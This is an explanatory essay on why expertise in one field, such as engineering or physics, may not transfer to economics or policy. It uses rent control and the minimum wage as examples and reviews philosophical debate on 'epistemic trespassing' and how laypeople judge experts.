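# Why expertise in one field may not transfer to judgements about economics, sociology or governance

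## What it means for expertise to transfer

Expertise transfers when the knowledge and skills that let people answer questions well in one subject also let them do so in another. This matters in public life because accomplished scientists, engineers and company founders often make confident claims about economies, societies and governments, which few of them have studied. Psychologists have tested transfer in learners for more than a century. More recently, philosophers have asked when experts may pass judgement outside their own subject.

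Suppose a local newspaper asks a structural engineer, who has spent twenty years designing apartment blocks, whether the city should cap rents. She knows what a building costs, how long it takes to put up and how it can fail, and she is good with numbers. It seems obvious to her that a cap keeps rents down, so she recommends one.

The engineer has left out how landlords and tenants respond to rent control. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) studied San Francisco, where a 1994 law change put some homes under rent control and left others outside it. Rent control raised tenants' probability of staying at their address by nearly 20%. But the affected landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15%, by selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping their buildings. Diamond and colleagues estimate that this raised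 rents across the city by 5.1%. The engineer could not have found these effects by rechecking her calculations, because they don't follow from mechanics.

### Fields, skills and evidence

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions together with the evidence and skills people need to answer them. A field can be far narrower than a university discipline. The effect of rent control on housing supply is a field, and many economists are outsiders to it. Expertise means having enough of a field's evidence, and enough skill in interpreting it, to answer the field's questions reliably. Degrees, prizes and fame are social markers that may or may not accompany expertise. Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement in a field where one lacks this competence,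 and he argues that people who notice they are doing it should usually become less confident.

The engineer's statistical skills might serve her quite well when she studies rents, but she remains a novice about the evidence until she reads the San Francisco records.

Company founders raise a further difficulty, because they have mostly shown that they can do something rather than explain it. Brownstein (2018), in *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment*, adopts Weinstein's 1993 distinction between epistemic experts, who can give strong justifications for a range of claims, and performative experts, who can carry out a skill well, as an Olympic sprinter does. Physicians are usually both. Someone who has built a large firm is plainly a performative expert at building that kind of firm, but may not be able to explain why firms in general succeed, let alone why economies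 grow.

Many social questions belong to no single field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when the evidence or skills for answering it come from two or more fields. One of his examples is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Rent control is also a hybridized question, and the engineer has some of the relevant knowledge. She probably knows better than most economists what it costs to turn a rental block into condominiums, which affects how many landlords will do it. But she was mistaken to treat that knowledge as enough to answer the whole question.

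Psychologists call transfer near when the old and new settings are alike, and far when they differ in subject, place, time or purpose. An engineer attempts near transfer when she moves from office blocks to hospitals, and far transfer when she moves from load calculations to the behaviour of landlords. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) divides this distance into nine dimensions. Three describe what a person carries over, such as the kind of skill and the demands on memory. The other six describe the context, including the subject matter, the physical setting, the time that has passed and the purpose. The engineer's second move is far in subject and purpose, since she goes from a design that a client has specified to advice for a public that disagrees about what it wants. It is nearer on other dimensions, because she may be reading the same sort of graphs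 at the same desk.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust

People who say that expertise may not transfer often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first, about accuracy, is that people who are usually right in their own field may be right much less often in another. To test this, a researcher has to ask experts from other fields questions with known answers, then compare their scores with those of insiders, laypeople or a simple mechanical rule. Whether expertise appears to transfer can depend on which comparison the researcher chooses.

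Experts who make judgements outside their field may keep their confidence but lose their accuracy. The relevant measure is calibration, the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. About nine in ten of the statements that a well-calibrated person is 90% sure of are true. Good calibration does not require much knowledge, because a person who knows nothing about rents, and says so, can be as well calibrated as a specialist. An engineer could therefore lose nearly all her accuracy outside her field and do little harm, provided her confidence fell too.

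Audiences may also keep trusting a speaker outside the field where he or she earned that trust. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, tested lay trust with short biographies of invented experts. When 498 participants did not know an expert's opinions, a degree in a relevant subject raised their trust by about half a standard deviation. A degree from a famous university raised it by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is mildly reassuring because it means people notice whether a credential fits the question.

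The reassurance is weaker when people have opinions about the topic. In another of their experiments, 1,776 participants read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. Some read that the author had a medical degree and a long research record, and others that the author had a degree in mechanical engineering and much less research experience. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their view of abortion more than a medical researcher who did not, and agreement had more than twice the effect of qualifications. So an audience may believe an outsider because it likes the answer, and hardly consider the outsider's past achievements. The experiment covered one heated topic and did not include an eminent engineer, so it did not test how much eminence would have added.

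Audiences also have trouble telling good experts from those who merely sound plausible. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, reviews the cues that philosophers have recommended to laypeople, such as which speaker answers objections better. He argues that using them well in a real dispute takes expertise that laypeople lack. A well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates badly. If he is right, people who speak in public for a living, as many founders do, have an advantage with audiences that is not evidence of their accuracy.

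Examples of all three claims are easy to find, but the claims are hard to test, largely because of selection effects, which are misleading patterns that arise when only some cases come to anyone's notice. People tell stories about prize-winning chemists who say foolish things about society, but not about those who say sensible things or decline to comment. With founders the bias can run the other way, because those who trusted their instincts and grew rich give interviews about their instincts, while those who did the same and went bankrupt are seldom invited. Levy describes a similar problem in research called the file-drawer effect, in which studies that find nothing are harder to publish, so a summary of the published ones exaggerates the true effect.

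### Socrates and the craftsmen

Plato's *Apology* contains an early version of this complaint. At his trial, Socrates tells the court that he tested an oracle about his own wisdom by questioning people reputed to be wise. He went first to the public men, then to the poets and finally to the craftsmen. He says the craftsmen knew many fine things that he did not, but because each practised his craft well, each also thought himself very wise in other, more important matters, and "this folly of theirs obscured that wisdom" (22d–e).

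Socrates grants that the craftsmen's expertise was real. He objects to their confidence about other matters, which he attributes to their success at their craft. On his account, greater skill doesn't protect a craftsman from this mistake, because the skill is what misleads him. Researchers can test this psychological hypothesis, but Plato's text can't serve as the test, because it is a defence speech in which Socrates is the only examiner and nobody else checks his judgement of the craftsmen.

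People who quote Plato's Apology against meddling outsiders tend to leave out the politicians. They come closest to being insiders, since the city's affairs were their own business. Socrates found that the craftsmen knew their craft, but that the politicians with the highest reputations were almost the most deficient and people of less repute had better sense.

### A fact, a forecast, a cause and a recommendation

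Outsiders can make different kinds of claims about society, and what would prove a claim wrong depends on its kind. Suppose the engineer had said only that four in ten of the city's homes are under rent control. That is a factual claim, and anyone with access to the housing register could quickly check it. Factual claims about society are sometimes harder to check, because people can count the wrong homes or define "controlled" in different ways, but everyone knows what sort of record would settle the dispute.

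Suppose instead that she had forecast higher average rents in three years' time. The critic would have to wait to check the forecast, and could do so only if she had named a date and a measure. If she had put the chance at 80% and rents fell, that one failure would prove little, because she had allowed a one-in-five chance of it. The critic would need many forecasts to judge her as a forecaster. Even a good record would not show that her explanations were right, since rents may rise for reasons she never thought of.

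"A rent cap would make the city cheaper for tenants" is a causal claim. It is hard to check because it compares the city with a cap to the same city, over the same years, without one, and no one can observe both. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, call this counterfactual prediction and distinguish it from description and ordinary prediction. Even with perfect observational data, a causal estimate cannot be scored against what happened, as a predictive model can, because the estimate rests partly on assumptions about what influences what.

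Their main example is medical. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether smoking in pregnancy raises infant mortality, and adjusts for everything correlated with both, including birth weight. Smoking affects birth weight, so adjusting for it distorts the result, and among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers appear to survive better. The analyst can't detect this error from the data alone, but someone who understands pregnancy would know to leave birth weight out.

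Rent control is easy to misjudge in the same way. Cities may well adopt it because rents are already climbing, in which case a plain comparison of cities with and without it would make the policy look like the cause of the increase. The San Francisco study is more convincing because the 1994 law allowed researchers to compare newly controlled homes with others. A comparison like that, or a randomized experiment where one is possible, can show that a causal claim is wrong, and so can a critic who finds a false assumption behind it.

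Hernán and colleagues also suggest why people from technical fields overlook this difficulty. In Go, the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible, and a program can play as many games as needed. A self-driving car obeys physical laws. In such systems, anyone who can predict what will happen can also predict what would happen under a different action, so the distinction between prediction and causation hardly matters. They think this background explains much of the "can do" attitude that many computer scientists bring to health and social questions, though this is an impression they did not measure. It fits engineering, where the same equations can be used to predict how a beam will behave and how it would behave if it were thicker. Engineering is also what psychologists call a kind learning environment, in which errors show up quickly and clearly. The effects of a rent law, by contrast,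 take years to appear and are mixed with the effects of other changes.

She told the newspaper that the city *should* cap rents. A policy recommendation contains causal claims and adds a judgement about whose interests count for how much. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Diamond and colleagues, who conducted the San Francisco study, put the cost of the higher citywide rents to tenants at $2.9 billion, of which future residents bear 42%. The people already living in the city seem to have gained on balance, at the expense of those who came later. Two readers could accept all these figures and still disagree about the law, because one cares most about keeping present tenants in their homes and the other about people who have yet to arrive. More data would not settle that disagreement, but a critic can still defeat a recommendation by refuting its causal premises, pointing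 to an effect that its author overlooked, or finding a better way to the same end. Diamond and colleagues suggest that government insurance against rent increases might protect tenants with a smaller loss of housing.

Economists also overstep their expertise. The nineteenth-century economist Nassau Senior warned in *Political Economy* that an economist's conclusions "do not authorize him in adding a single syllable of advice". He defined economics as the study of wealth, whereas lawmaking deals with welfare, of which wealth is only a part. He left advice to the writer or statesman who has considered all the causes that affect welfare. By that standard, an economist who recommends a rent law also goes beyond his or her field, though less far than an engineer who does the same.

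### Able outsiders and unreliable insiders

Expertise can sometimes transfer between fields. Ballantyne, though wary of experts trespassing on other fields, accepts that skills can carry over, and thinks success is more likely when the outsider has reason to believe that the two fields share a deep structure. Barnett and Ceci concluded that a century of research gives substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but that for many key questions nobody had tested the conditions that matter. They thought it misguided to look for a single figure for how much far transfer occurs. Outsiders can also learn the new field. An engineer who spends two years reading the housing literature, and has housing economists criticise her drafts, may end up knowing the field, and her original training is then no reason to discount her judgement.

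A field's experts may often be wrong even if outsiders are worse, and the definitions of expertise allow for this. Levy counts people as experts if they are significantly more reliable than non-experts in their domain, but they could meet that standard and still make many mistakes. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of his views were false, because he had the evidence then available and the skill to weigh it. In a field where the evidence is thin, even the best-informed person may have little to offer.

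Rent control is a fairly good case for the insiders, though even here they know less than one might hope. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, reviewed many studies and found that controls slow rent growth in the homes they cover but have a wide range of adverse effects elsewhere. These findings show that the engineer's answer was too simple, but a city council could not use them to predict what a particular law would do on balance. DIW Berlin calls its summary of the same literature "very far from delivering a complete picture on the net effects".

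## The philosophical argument against judging outside one's field

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for his chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Later he told the public that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies, concluded that the doses had no such effects, and came to regard him as a crackpot. He accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne opens his paper on epistemic trespassing with this story, and adds that vitamin C manufacturers financed Pauling's promotion of the vitamin and made fortunes from supplements.

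Ballantyne chose Pauling's case knowing how it ended, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. He needs to show that Pauling's confidence was unreasonable regardless of what the studies would find, and he spends most of his paper trying to do so.

### From missing evidence to lower confidence

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Answering the question reliably takes evidence or skills from outside the expert's own field.
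2. The expert lacks some of that evidence or some of those skills.
3. Judging without them is not a reliable or responsible way to reach an answer.
4. An expert who realises all this therefore has a reason to become less confident, unless he also has good reason to think that his case is an exception.

A radio host might ask a physicist who has spent his career studying turbulence whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The physicist might say that raising it would destroy jobs, because people buy less of anything when its price goes up.

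The number of jobs lost to a minimum wage depends on how employers respond. They can dismiss people, cut hours, raise prices or accept lower profits. Where few firms compete for workers, a firm may pay them less than they add to its revenue, and economics textbooks explain why a modest minimum wage need not reduce employment in such a market. The physicist's rule is a reasonable starting point, which economists also use, but predicting job losses requires facts about employers that the study of turbulence does not teach.

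Ballantyne distinguishes three ways of falling short, any of which could apply to the physicist. He may lack both the evidence and the skills, having never read a study of wages or learned how to judge one. He may have the skills but lack the evidence, because he handles noisy data every day and could find the flaws in a regression but has never looked at a payroll record. Or he may have the evidence but be unable to weigh it, having spent a summer reading thirty papers without understanding why an economist would rather compare neighbouring counties than distant states. Most physicists would probably say that they have the skills and lack only the evidence, which is the most comfortable answer because a few weeks' reading would seem to fix the problem.

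When the physicist notices what he is missing, he can have a reason to doubt his belief about jobs even though he has learned nothing new about jobs. Ballantyne calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how someone reached a belief rather than about whether the belief is true. Similarly, a cook who discovers that her oven thermometer is broken should be less sure that the roast is done, though she has learned nothing about the oven's temperature.

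Ballantyne considers the objection that the physicist's rule about prices may be a reliable quick test, which would let him leave the slow methods to the economists. In the same way, a mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault can trust its result without wondering what a test that takes several hours would show. Ballantyne answers that the physicist knows the question is hybridized, and so has reason to doubt that the resources of one field are enough.

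That answer is a little too quick. Ballantyne first says that answering hybridized questions reliably requires evidence or skills from several fields, but he then describes them as questions that experts in different fields could each try to answer with their own resources. The first description rules out a quick test by definition. Under the second, one might exist, but the physicist would have to find out whether his rule is one. He could do that by checking it against what happened after past increases in the minimum wage, which would be labour economics.

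The conclusion is also weaker than the word "trespassing" suggests. Ballantyne doesn't say how far confidence should fall, and a physicist who went from 95% sure to 90% sure would say much the same thing on the radio. He objects to outsiders holding confident opinions about a question, but not to their investigating it. They can also stop being outsiders, as the philosopher Al Mele did by learning enough neuroscience to assess neuroscientists' claim that free will was an illusion. And they can make conditional statements. Using only arithmetic, the physicist could have usefully told listeners, with complete confidence, that if a 10% rise in the minimum wage cuts the affected workers' hours by less than 9%, their total pay goes up, since 1.10 × 0.91 is just over 1.

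### Overlapping fields and disputed borders

Ballantyne treats every judgement outside an expert's own field as suspect until the expert can excuse it. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, thinks this is wrong about ordinary cases. Watson, a hospital ethicist, describes a cancer patient for whom an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The haematologist in charge of the patient's care rejects the advice, because a transplant requires good nutrition and this patient can't get it. Although she has overruled a cancer specialist on cancer treatment, she has acted responsibly and needs no special excuse, because the two doctors share a framework for caring for patients and she knows more about this patient's situation.

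Watson claims that an expert has authority in another field only to the extent that the two competences overlap. An estate agent who has watched many buyers go through the mortgage process can reasonably say that a document contains a mistake, and the lender should take her seriously. A hospital lawyer who helps draft the policy on brain death can speak about its criteria, but would be trespassing if he advised on ventilator settings.

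For support, Watson cites studies in which teamwork between medical specialists cut errors by around 20%. These studies are good evidence for having different kinds of expert work together, where each can hear the others' objections, but not that a specialist does well alone on somebody else's subject, which is what the physicist is attempting.

A physicist's expertise is only partly relevant to economics. If a paper on wages treats 500 workers at one firm as 500 independent observations, it will overstate the precision of its results, and the physicist may well notice. He has no comparable basis for judging what a restaurant manager does when staff cost more, though the manager has some. Watson accepts that worries should grow as the connection between two fields weakens, so his objection defends many everyday judgements outside one's field, but Ballantyne's argument still largely applies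 to the physicist.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides where one field ends and another begins. Ballantyne counts the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on religion because philosophers of religion complain that he attacks straw men. Smith points out that Dawkins has made religion his main subject for at least a decade and no longer does biology. He also wonders why religion should belong to philosophers rather than to clergy or sociologists. In practice, he says, communities of experts certify their own members and deny outsiders any right to review the decision.

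Ballantyne has a partial answer, because he defines a field as a set of questions, and no group has exclusive rights to those. By his definition the physicist trespasses because he doesn't know how employers behave, whether or not he belongs to the American Economic Association. But a radio producer judging a guest's competence will look at that sort of membership, and Smith is right that a community can abuse membership to keep its critics out.

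### What the listeners are owed

Ballantyne's principle gives a reason for doubt only to people who realise that they are trespassing. Pauling seems not to have realised it, so the principle would have given him no reason to doubt his judgement. Such a mistake doesn't surprise Ballantyne, since people who know little about a subject are often poor judges of how little they know.

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that a good account of epistemic trespassing should explain why it is wrong even when trespassers don't acknowledge what they are doing, and why it matters that they are experts. Many people with no expertise hold firm views about the minimum wage without evidence, but nobody calls them trespassers. DiPaolo's answer is that trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it.

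The setting therefore matters. When the physicist talks about wages at a family dinner, his relatives know him and discount what he says. On the radio, after the host introduces him as a distinguished scientist, listeners can't tell where his competence ends, and some will believe him because of his work on turbulence. If DiPaolo is right, he has misused their trust even if his answer about jobs is correct.

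The argument also suggests a remedy, and the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes one: when listeners might mistake experts' remarks for expert testimony, the experts should say that they are not. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, thinks this is too lenient for a courtroom, where expert witnesses should not make such claims at all. In *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, one interviewee was troubled by people who "fluidly move across boundaries" without declaring which areas they know. But the interviewees also found it hard to say where one area of expertise stops, which makes it hard to tell an audience when they have left their own. Some thought their training let them speak about neighbouring fields better than a layperson, if not as well as a specialist.

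DiPaolo and Ballantyne largely answer different questions. DiPaolo asks how experts should treat an audience, while Ballantyne asks what they should believe. A physicist who never mentions his opinion of the minimum wage is still overconfident by Ballantyne's standard, but he has not abused anyone's trust. DiPaolo's question is more pressing for public debate.

### "Economics has nothing to teach me"

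Ballantyne then considers three defences that might let a trespasser keep his confidence. The boldest is that the other field contains nothing relevant. The physicist might say that economics is not a real science, so he loses nothing by ignoring it.

Such dismissals can be reasonable. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, yet he rejects their claims because he has good reason to think their methods don't work. But he thinks outsiders rarely have such good reason. To learn that a field's methods don't work, a person usually has to study it closely or rely on someone who has, and close study may turn him into an insider. Outsiders also dismiss fields too easily. Many philosophers have told Ballantyne that the Gettier problem, a long-running puzzle about the definition of knowledge in his own speciality, was "a complete waste of time".

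Smith believes that rotten fields are a serious problem. He uses the term "epistemic squatting" for groups that occupy a subject without the expertise they claim. His main example is the "freshwater" school of American macroeconomists, who in his view spent decades building models that bore little resemblance to reality, promoted one another's work, won Nobel prizes and then gave very bad advice during and after the financial crisis. This is one side's verdict in a long dispute among economists. Even if it is fair, it gives the physicist little help. Smith himself says that the people who exposed the school were mostly scholars from adjacent fields, such as Paul Krugman, himself an economist. These critics could read the school's models. Someone who knew only that a group of macroeconomists had failed in the crisis would know nothing about the quality of research on minimum wages, which other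 economists do with other methods.

Smith's example does count against a different inference, that specialists are right because they agree. He says that other economists had been criticising the freshwater models accurately for years, but that this made no difference until someone put the case to the public.

### "My own evidence settles it"

A trespasser might instead claim that the evidence from his own field is conclusive. The physicist may feel that the rule that people buy less when prices rise is like a conservation law, which no amount of payroll data could overturn.

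Ballantyne replies by asking why, in that case, the debate continues. Anyone who thinks he has decisive proof should be able to explain why the people who study the question full-time still disagree about it. They may have missed something obvious, or politics may have corrupted them. Both sometimes happen, but the physicist would need to know a good deal about labour economists to tell whether either has happened here, and he has claimed that he needn't know anything about them.

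Someone without expertise in a field can still point out errors of logic in it. Ballantyne notes that Socrates may not have had to trespass on other fields when he questioned the eminent men of Athens, because it can take no special knowledge to see that someone has contradicted himself. If a minister says that a wage increase will raise every employer's costs and cost no employer anything, a physicist can object with as much authority as anyone. That objection refutes the minister's case, but it doesn't show how many jobs the increase would eliminate.

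### "My skills carry over"

Ballantyne expects the claim that one's skills transfer to the other field to be among the most common defences, and it is the one that comes most naturally to scientists. A physicist can say that he has spent thirty years building models, testing them against data and discarding most of them, and that thinking about wages requires the same skills.

Ballantyne grants that skills sometimes carry over, but he thinks that trespassers seldom have good reason to believe that theirs have. He relies partly on experiments in which people who had mastered a skill failed to apply it when the setting changed slightly. He also points out that the trespasser has no track record in the new field. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz claims that he can play like Oscar Peterson, the sensible response is to ask him to play. A physicist who makes claims about wages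 has no past predictions about them that anyone could check.

Judging outside one's field also requires background knowledge. Scientists tend to describe their skills in general terms, such as "consider alternative explanations", but a person has to know what the alternatives are. If employment rose in states that increased their minimum wages, an economist would ask whether those states acted because their economies were already growing, and whether employers kept their staff but cut their hours. A physicist could follow either question but may not think to ask it. Even if all his skills carry over, he still lacks the evidence, so the defence that skills transfer could never be enough by itself.

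Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, disagree with Ballantyne and think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. A physicist who took a year off to read the minimum-wage literature might have both. They argue, however, that he would still not be entitled to his confidence, because he would lack a sense of how and to whom he ought to defer. By deference they mean taking the opinions of others and the shape of a debate very seriously, and dissenting with caution, rather than obeying. People acquire a sense of how to defer over long experience in a field, largely as know-how, and outsiders almost never have it.

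According to Levy, this know-how includes knowing which research to ignore. A biologist will dismiss whole lines of research as dead ends because others in her field have abandoned them, although she has never examined them herself. How much weight such collective judgements deserve varies between fields, even within a discipline. A physicist who has spent a year reading labour economics will have read abandoned work alongside current work, and the papers themselves don't show which is which. He might build his case on a famous result that labour economists stopped relying on long ago, even if his statistics were faultless.

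This seems a better explanation than Ballantyne's of how able, well-read outsiders go wrong. But if the freshwater economists were as mistaken as Smith believes, years among them would have taught a newcomer to defer to the wrong people, and an outsider's lack of deference would have been an advantage.

### What outsiders contribute

Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing and hardly considers the benefits. He lists the mathematician John von Neumann's work in economics, the brewer W. S. Gosset's in statistics, and the physicist Richard Feynman's part in explaining the *Challenger* disaster. This list of successes has the same weakness as a list of failures that begins with Pauling, but Smith also has better evidence. He quotes the business researchers Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier, who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters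 how to make safety gear that people would be willing to wear. Each group thought of more novel solutions for the other groups' gear than for its own. Watson gives a similar example. InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly, posted 21 problems online that Lilly's chemists couldn't solve. Outsiders solved just over a third of them, including one solved by a lawyer who worked on chemical patents.

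In these cases, the outsider proposed an idea that others could test. If a lawyer's suggestion for a chemical process fails, the chemists discard it and lose little time. The physicist on the radio, however, is offering a verdict that listeners cannot test. Ballantyne can therefore welcome InnoCentive's work, since he objects to outsiders' confident opinions and not to their proposals.

The hardest case Smith raises for Ballantyne is Zeynep Tufekci, who challenged official guidance on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Smith says that she and other trespassers probably saved many lives, and that the health authorities later admitted their mistake. If Tufekci had followed Ballantyne's advice and become less confident, she might have kept quiet. But she could have followed it and still spoken up, because someone who thinks a cheap precaution is 60% likely to work has reason enough to argue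 for it in public, and can say how sure she is. An editor might not print such a tentative argument, however. Ballantyne's advice is also most likely to be taken by conscientious outsiders, and is unlikely to have reached the people who spread false claims about vaccines, who Smith acknowledges were outsiders too.

Ballantyne himself recommends that people never trespass alone on difficult questions. The physicist could try his answer on a labour economist before he goes on air, and if it sounds right to her, he has better grounds for it. Ballantyne compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land. Ballantyne concedes in a footnote that this raises a problem, because the physicist has to choose which economist to ask and is not an expert on economists.

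### Einstein on socialism

Outsiders also reply that public policy concerns values, and nobody is an expert on those. Albert Einstein makes this argument at the start of "Why Socialism?", an essay he wrote in 1949 for the first issue of the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*. He says that someone who is not an expert on economic and social issues should still express views about socialism.

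Einstein gives two main reasons. The first is that economists have trouble discovering general laws, because many factors affect what they observe and are very hard to evaluate separately. The second is that socialism has a social and ethical aim, whereas science can at most supply the means to an end and can't create the end. He concludes that people should not overestimate scientific methods in human problems, or assume that only experts have a right to speak about how to organise society.

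What he says about economics is largely true, but it also weakens his own judgements about it. If the causes are hard for economists to separate, they are no easier for a physicist, so everyone should be less sure.

The physicist's point about ends is stronger, and an argument by the philosopher Fileva supports it. She wrote *What Do Experts Know?* in April 2020, when governments had imposed lockdowns on the advice of epidemiologists. She argues that this advice went beyond epidemiology in two ways. It depended on economic and psychological harms that epidemiologists don't study, and on how to weigh those harms against deaths from the virus, on which they have no special authority. Even if every epidemiologist had favoured a lockdown, she says, their agreement would not have amounted to expert knowledge that it was right. The same applies to an economist who recommends a minimum wage. So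 when the physicist says that low-paid workers deserve more even if everyone's lunch costs more, no economist can overrule him by appealing to expertise.

Later in the essay, Einstein goes beyond ends and makes claims about what would happen. He says that only a socialist economy can eliminate the evils of capitalism, and that a planned economy would share out the work among all who are able to do it and guarantee everyone a livelihood. His remarks about ethics don't support these claims. He also warns that a planned economy might come with the complete enslavement of the individual, and asks how to stop its officials from becoming all-powerful. He offers no answer, though people who had studied planned economies knew something about the question.

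The reply from values therefore applies to part of what an outsider says, but listeners have difficulty identifying that part because speakers seldom separate it from the rest. Someone who says "We should raise the minimum wage" may be relying on a judgement about fairness, a forecast about jobs, or a forecast that he finds easy to believe because of his judgement about fairness.

### How a layperson could tell

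That leaves the radio listener, who hears the physicist say that a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs and a labour economist say that it wouldn't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who is going to remain a novice can reasonably choose between two such people. The problem is an old one. Goldman finds it in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who is only pretending. Goldman proposes five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

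- how well each speaker rebuts the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- how people who are in a position to assess experts rate the two, which includes their qualifications
- whether either speaker has interests or biases that might distort the testimony
- how often each has been right before

Levy accepts that these are real marks of reliability and that people already use them, but he thinks that using them well in a lasting dispute takes expertise. The difficulty is not limited to rebuttals, where a practised debater has the advantage.

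Agreement among experts counts for more if they reached it independently, but a dissenter will say that they didn't and that the consensus is groupthink. Scientists constantly depend on one another, for good reasons, and only someone who knows the field can say whether they do so too much. Qualifications help an outsider choose between two sides only if one side lacks them. Frederick Seitz, one of the scientists who lent their names to campaigns of doubt about established research, was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. If the outsider asks other authorities to rate the speakers, he or she must still decide which authorities to trust.

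It is also hard for outsiders to judge how much financial interests bias each side of a dispute. People who doubt climate science may be funded by oil companies, but they reply that climate scientists need grants. An outsider needs some knowledge of how research funding works to see why the two are not equally corrupting.

Track records look the most promising, but Levy illustrates their limits with a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. On social questions, even specialists may disagree about what happened. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in rich countries, while others find that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. If specialists can't settle how many people a past recession killed, a layperson can't use the death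 toll to score anyone's predictions.

Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, while someone who thinks universities are corrupt will apply the same criteria and believe somebody else. He favours getting reliable news sources to more people over teaching novices to judge experts. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) argues for a more charitable attitude to trespassers and relies on public education to help people tell correct information from false. If Levy is right, such education will do little good in the disputes where people most need it.

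Satta is more hopeful, arguing that judges and jurors can often recognise moderate and severe trespassing from what they learn about a witness's credentials and record. His main example shows that they can do this but may fail to. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat on a guard during an escape attempt, and the state charged him with attempted murder. Texas law required that the act could have killed, and saliva does not transmit HIV. Richard Pollard, an infectious disease specialist who directed a virology laboratory and ran research on HIV, testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown that saliva could transmit the virus. A psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had read about AIDS on her own testified for the prosecution that it could. The jury convicted Weeks, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury had chosen to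 believe the prosecution's experts.

Anyone who compared these three witnesses' careers could have seen which one to believe. The jurors had some excuse, because the prosecution also called an infectious-disease physician, who said that the risk was low but not zero. Choosing between him and Pollard was harder, and Levy's pessimism seems justified there. Satta's method would have worked against the psychologist and the surgeon if the jurors had used it. The physicist on the radio is also an easy case. A listener can find out in a minute that he works on turbulence, although it would take longer to find out whether he has studied wages since.

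Watson suggests that novices consult a "council of trust", a few people from different fields close to the one in dispute who can disagree with each other. In 1999 a worried parent could have asked such a council about Andrew Wakefield's claim that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella was linked to autism. A medical researcher would have said that it was only one study, and an immunologist that Wakefield was a gastroenterologist. A listener weighing a claim about the minimum wage might ask a statistician and someone who runs the payroll for a chain of cafés. Watson admits that people tend to choose advisers who already share their views, and if they do, the council will only make them more certain of those views.

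In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen describes "cognitive islands", fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert because the field has no test that outsiders can apply and no link to a field that has one. Physics is not an island, because anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. That is a reason to trust nuclear engineers, who rely on particle physicists. Research on the minimum wage has produced nothing so visible. A radio listener may well have better grounds for trusting the physicist than the economist, but those grounds only cover what the physicist says about physics.

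## Why social questions teach slowly

A physicist who predicts the wrong reading on an instrument usually finds out the same day, but a minister who is wrong about the minimum wage may wait years for the figures, and economists may still disagree about how to interpret them. According to one psychological theory of when experience improves judgement, this difference in feedback matters a great deal.

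The psychologist Robin Hogarth contrasted kind learning environments with wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes two of Hogarth's examples. A meteorologist who forecasts rain for Tuesday finds out on Tuesday whether she was right. An emergency room doctor often never hears what happened to her patients, so her wrong diagnoses may feel the same to her as her right ones.

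Misleading feedback can be worse than none. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he infected patients because he didn't wash his hands. Their illness seemed to confirm his hunches, so more practice could only have made him more confident.

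Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts with excellent intuitions, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. A stock trader may have as much practice as the nurses but lacks such cues, because if traders could predict a share's price from public information, the price would already reflect that information.

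An environment can be regular without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she learns which bets are worth making because those bets make money over time. Likewise, societies often surprise people, but that alone doesn't show that nobody can learn about them.

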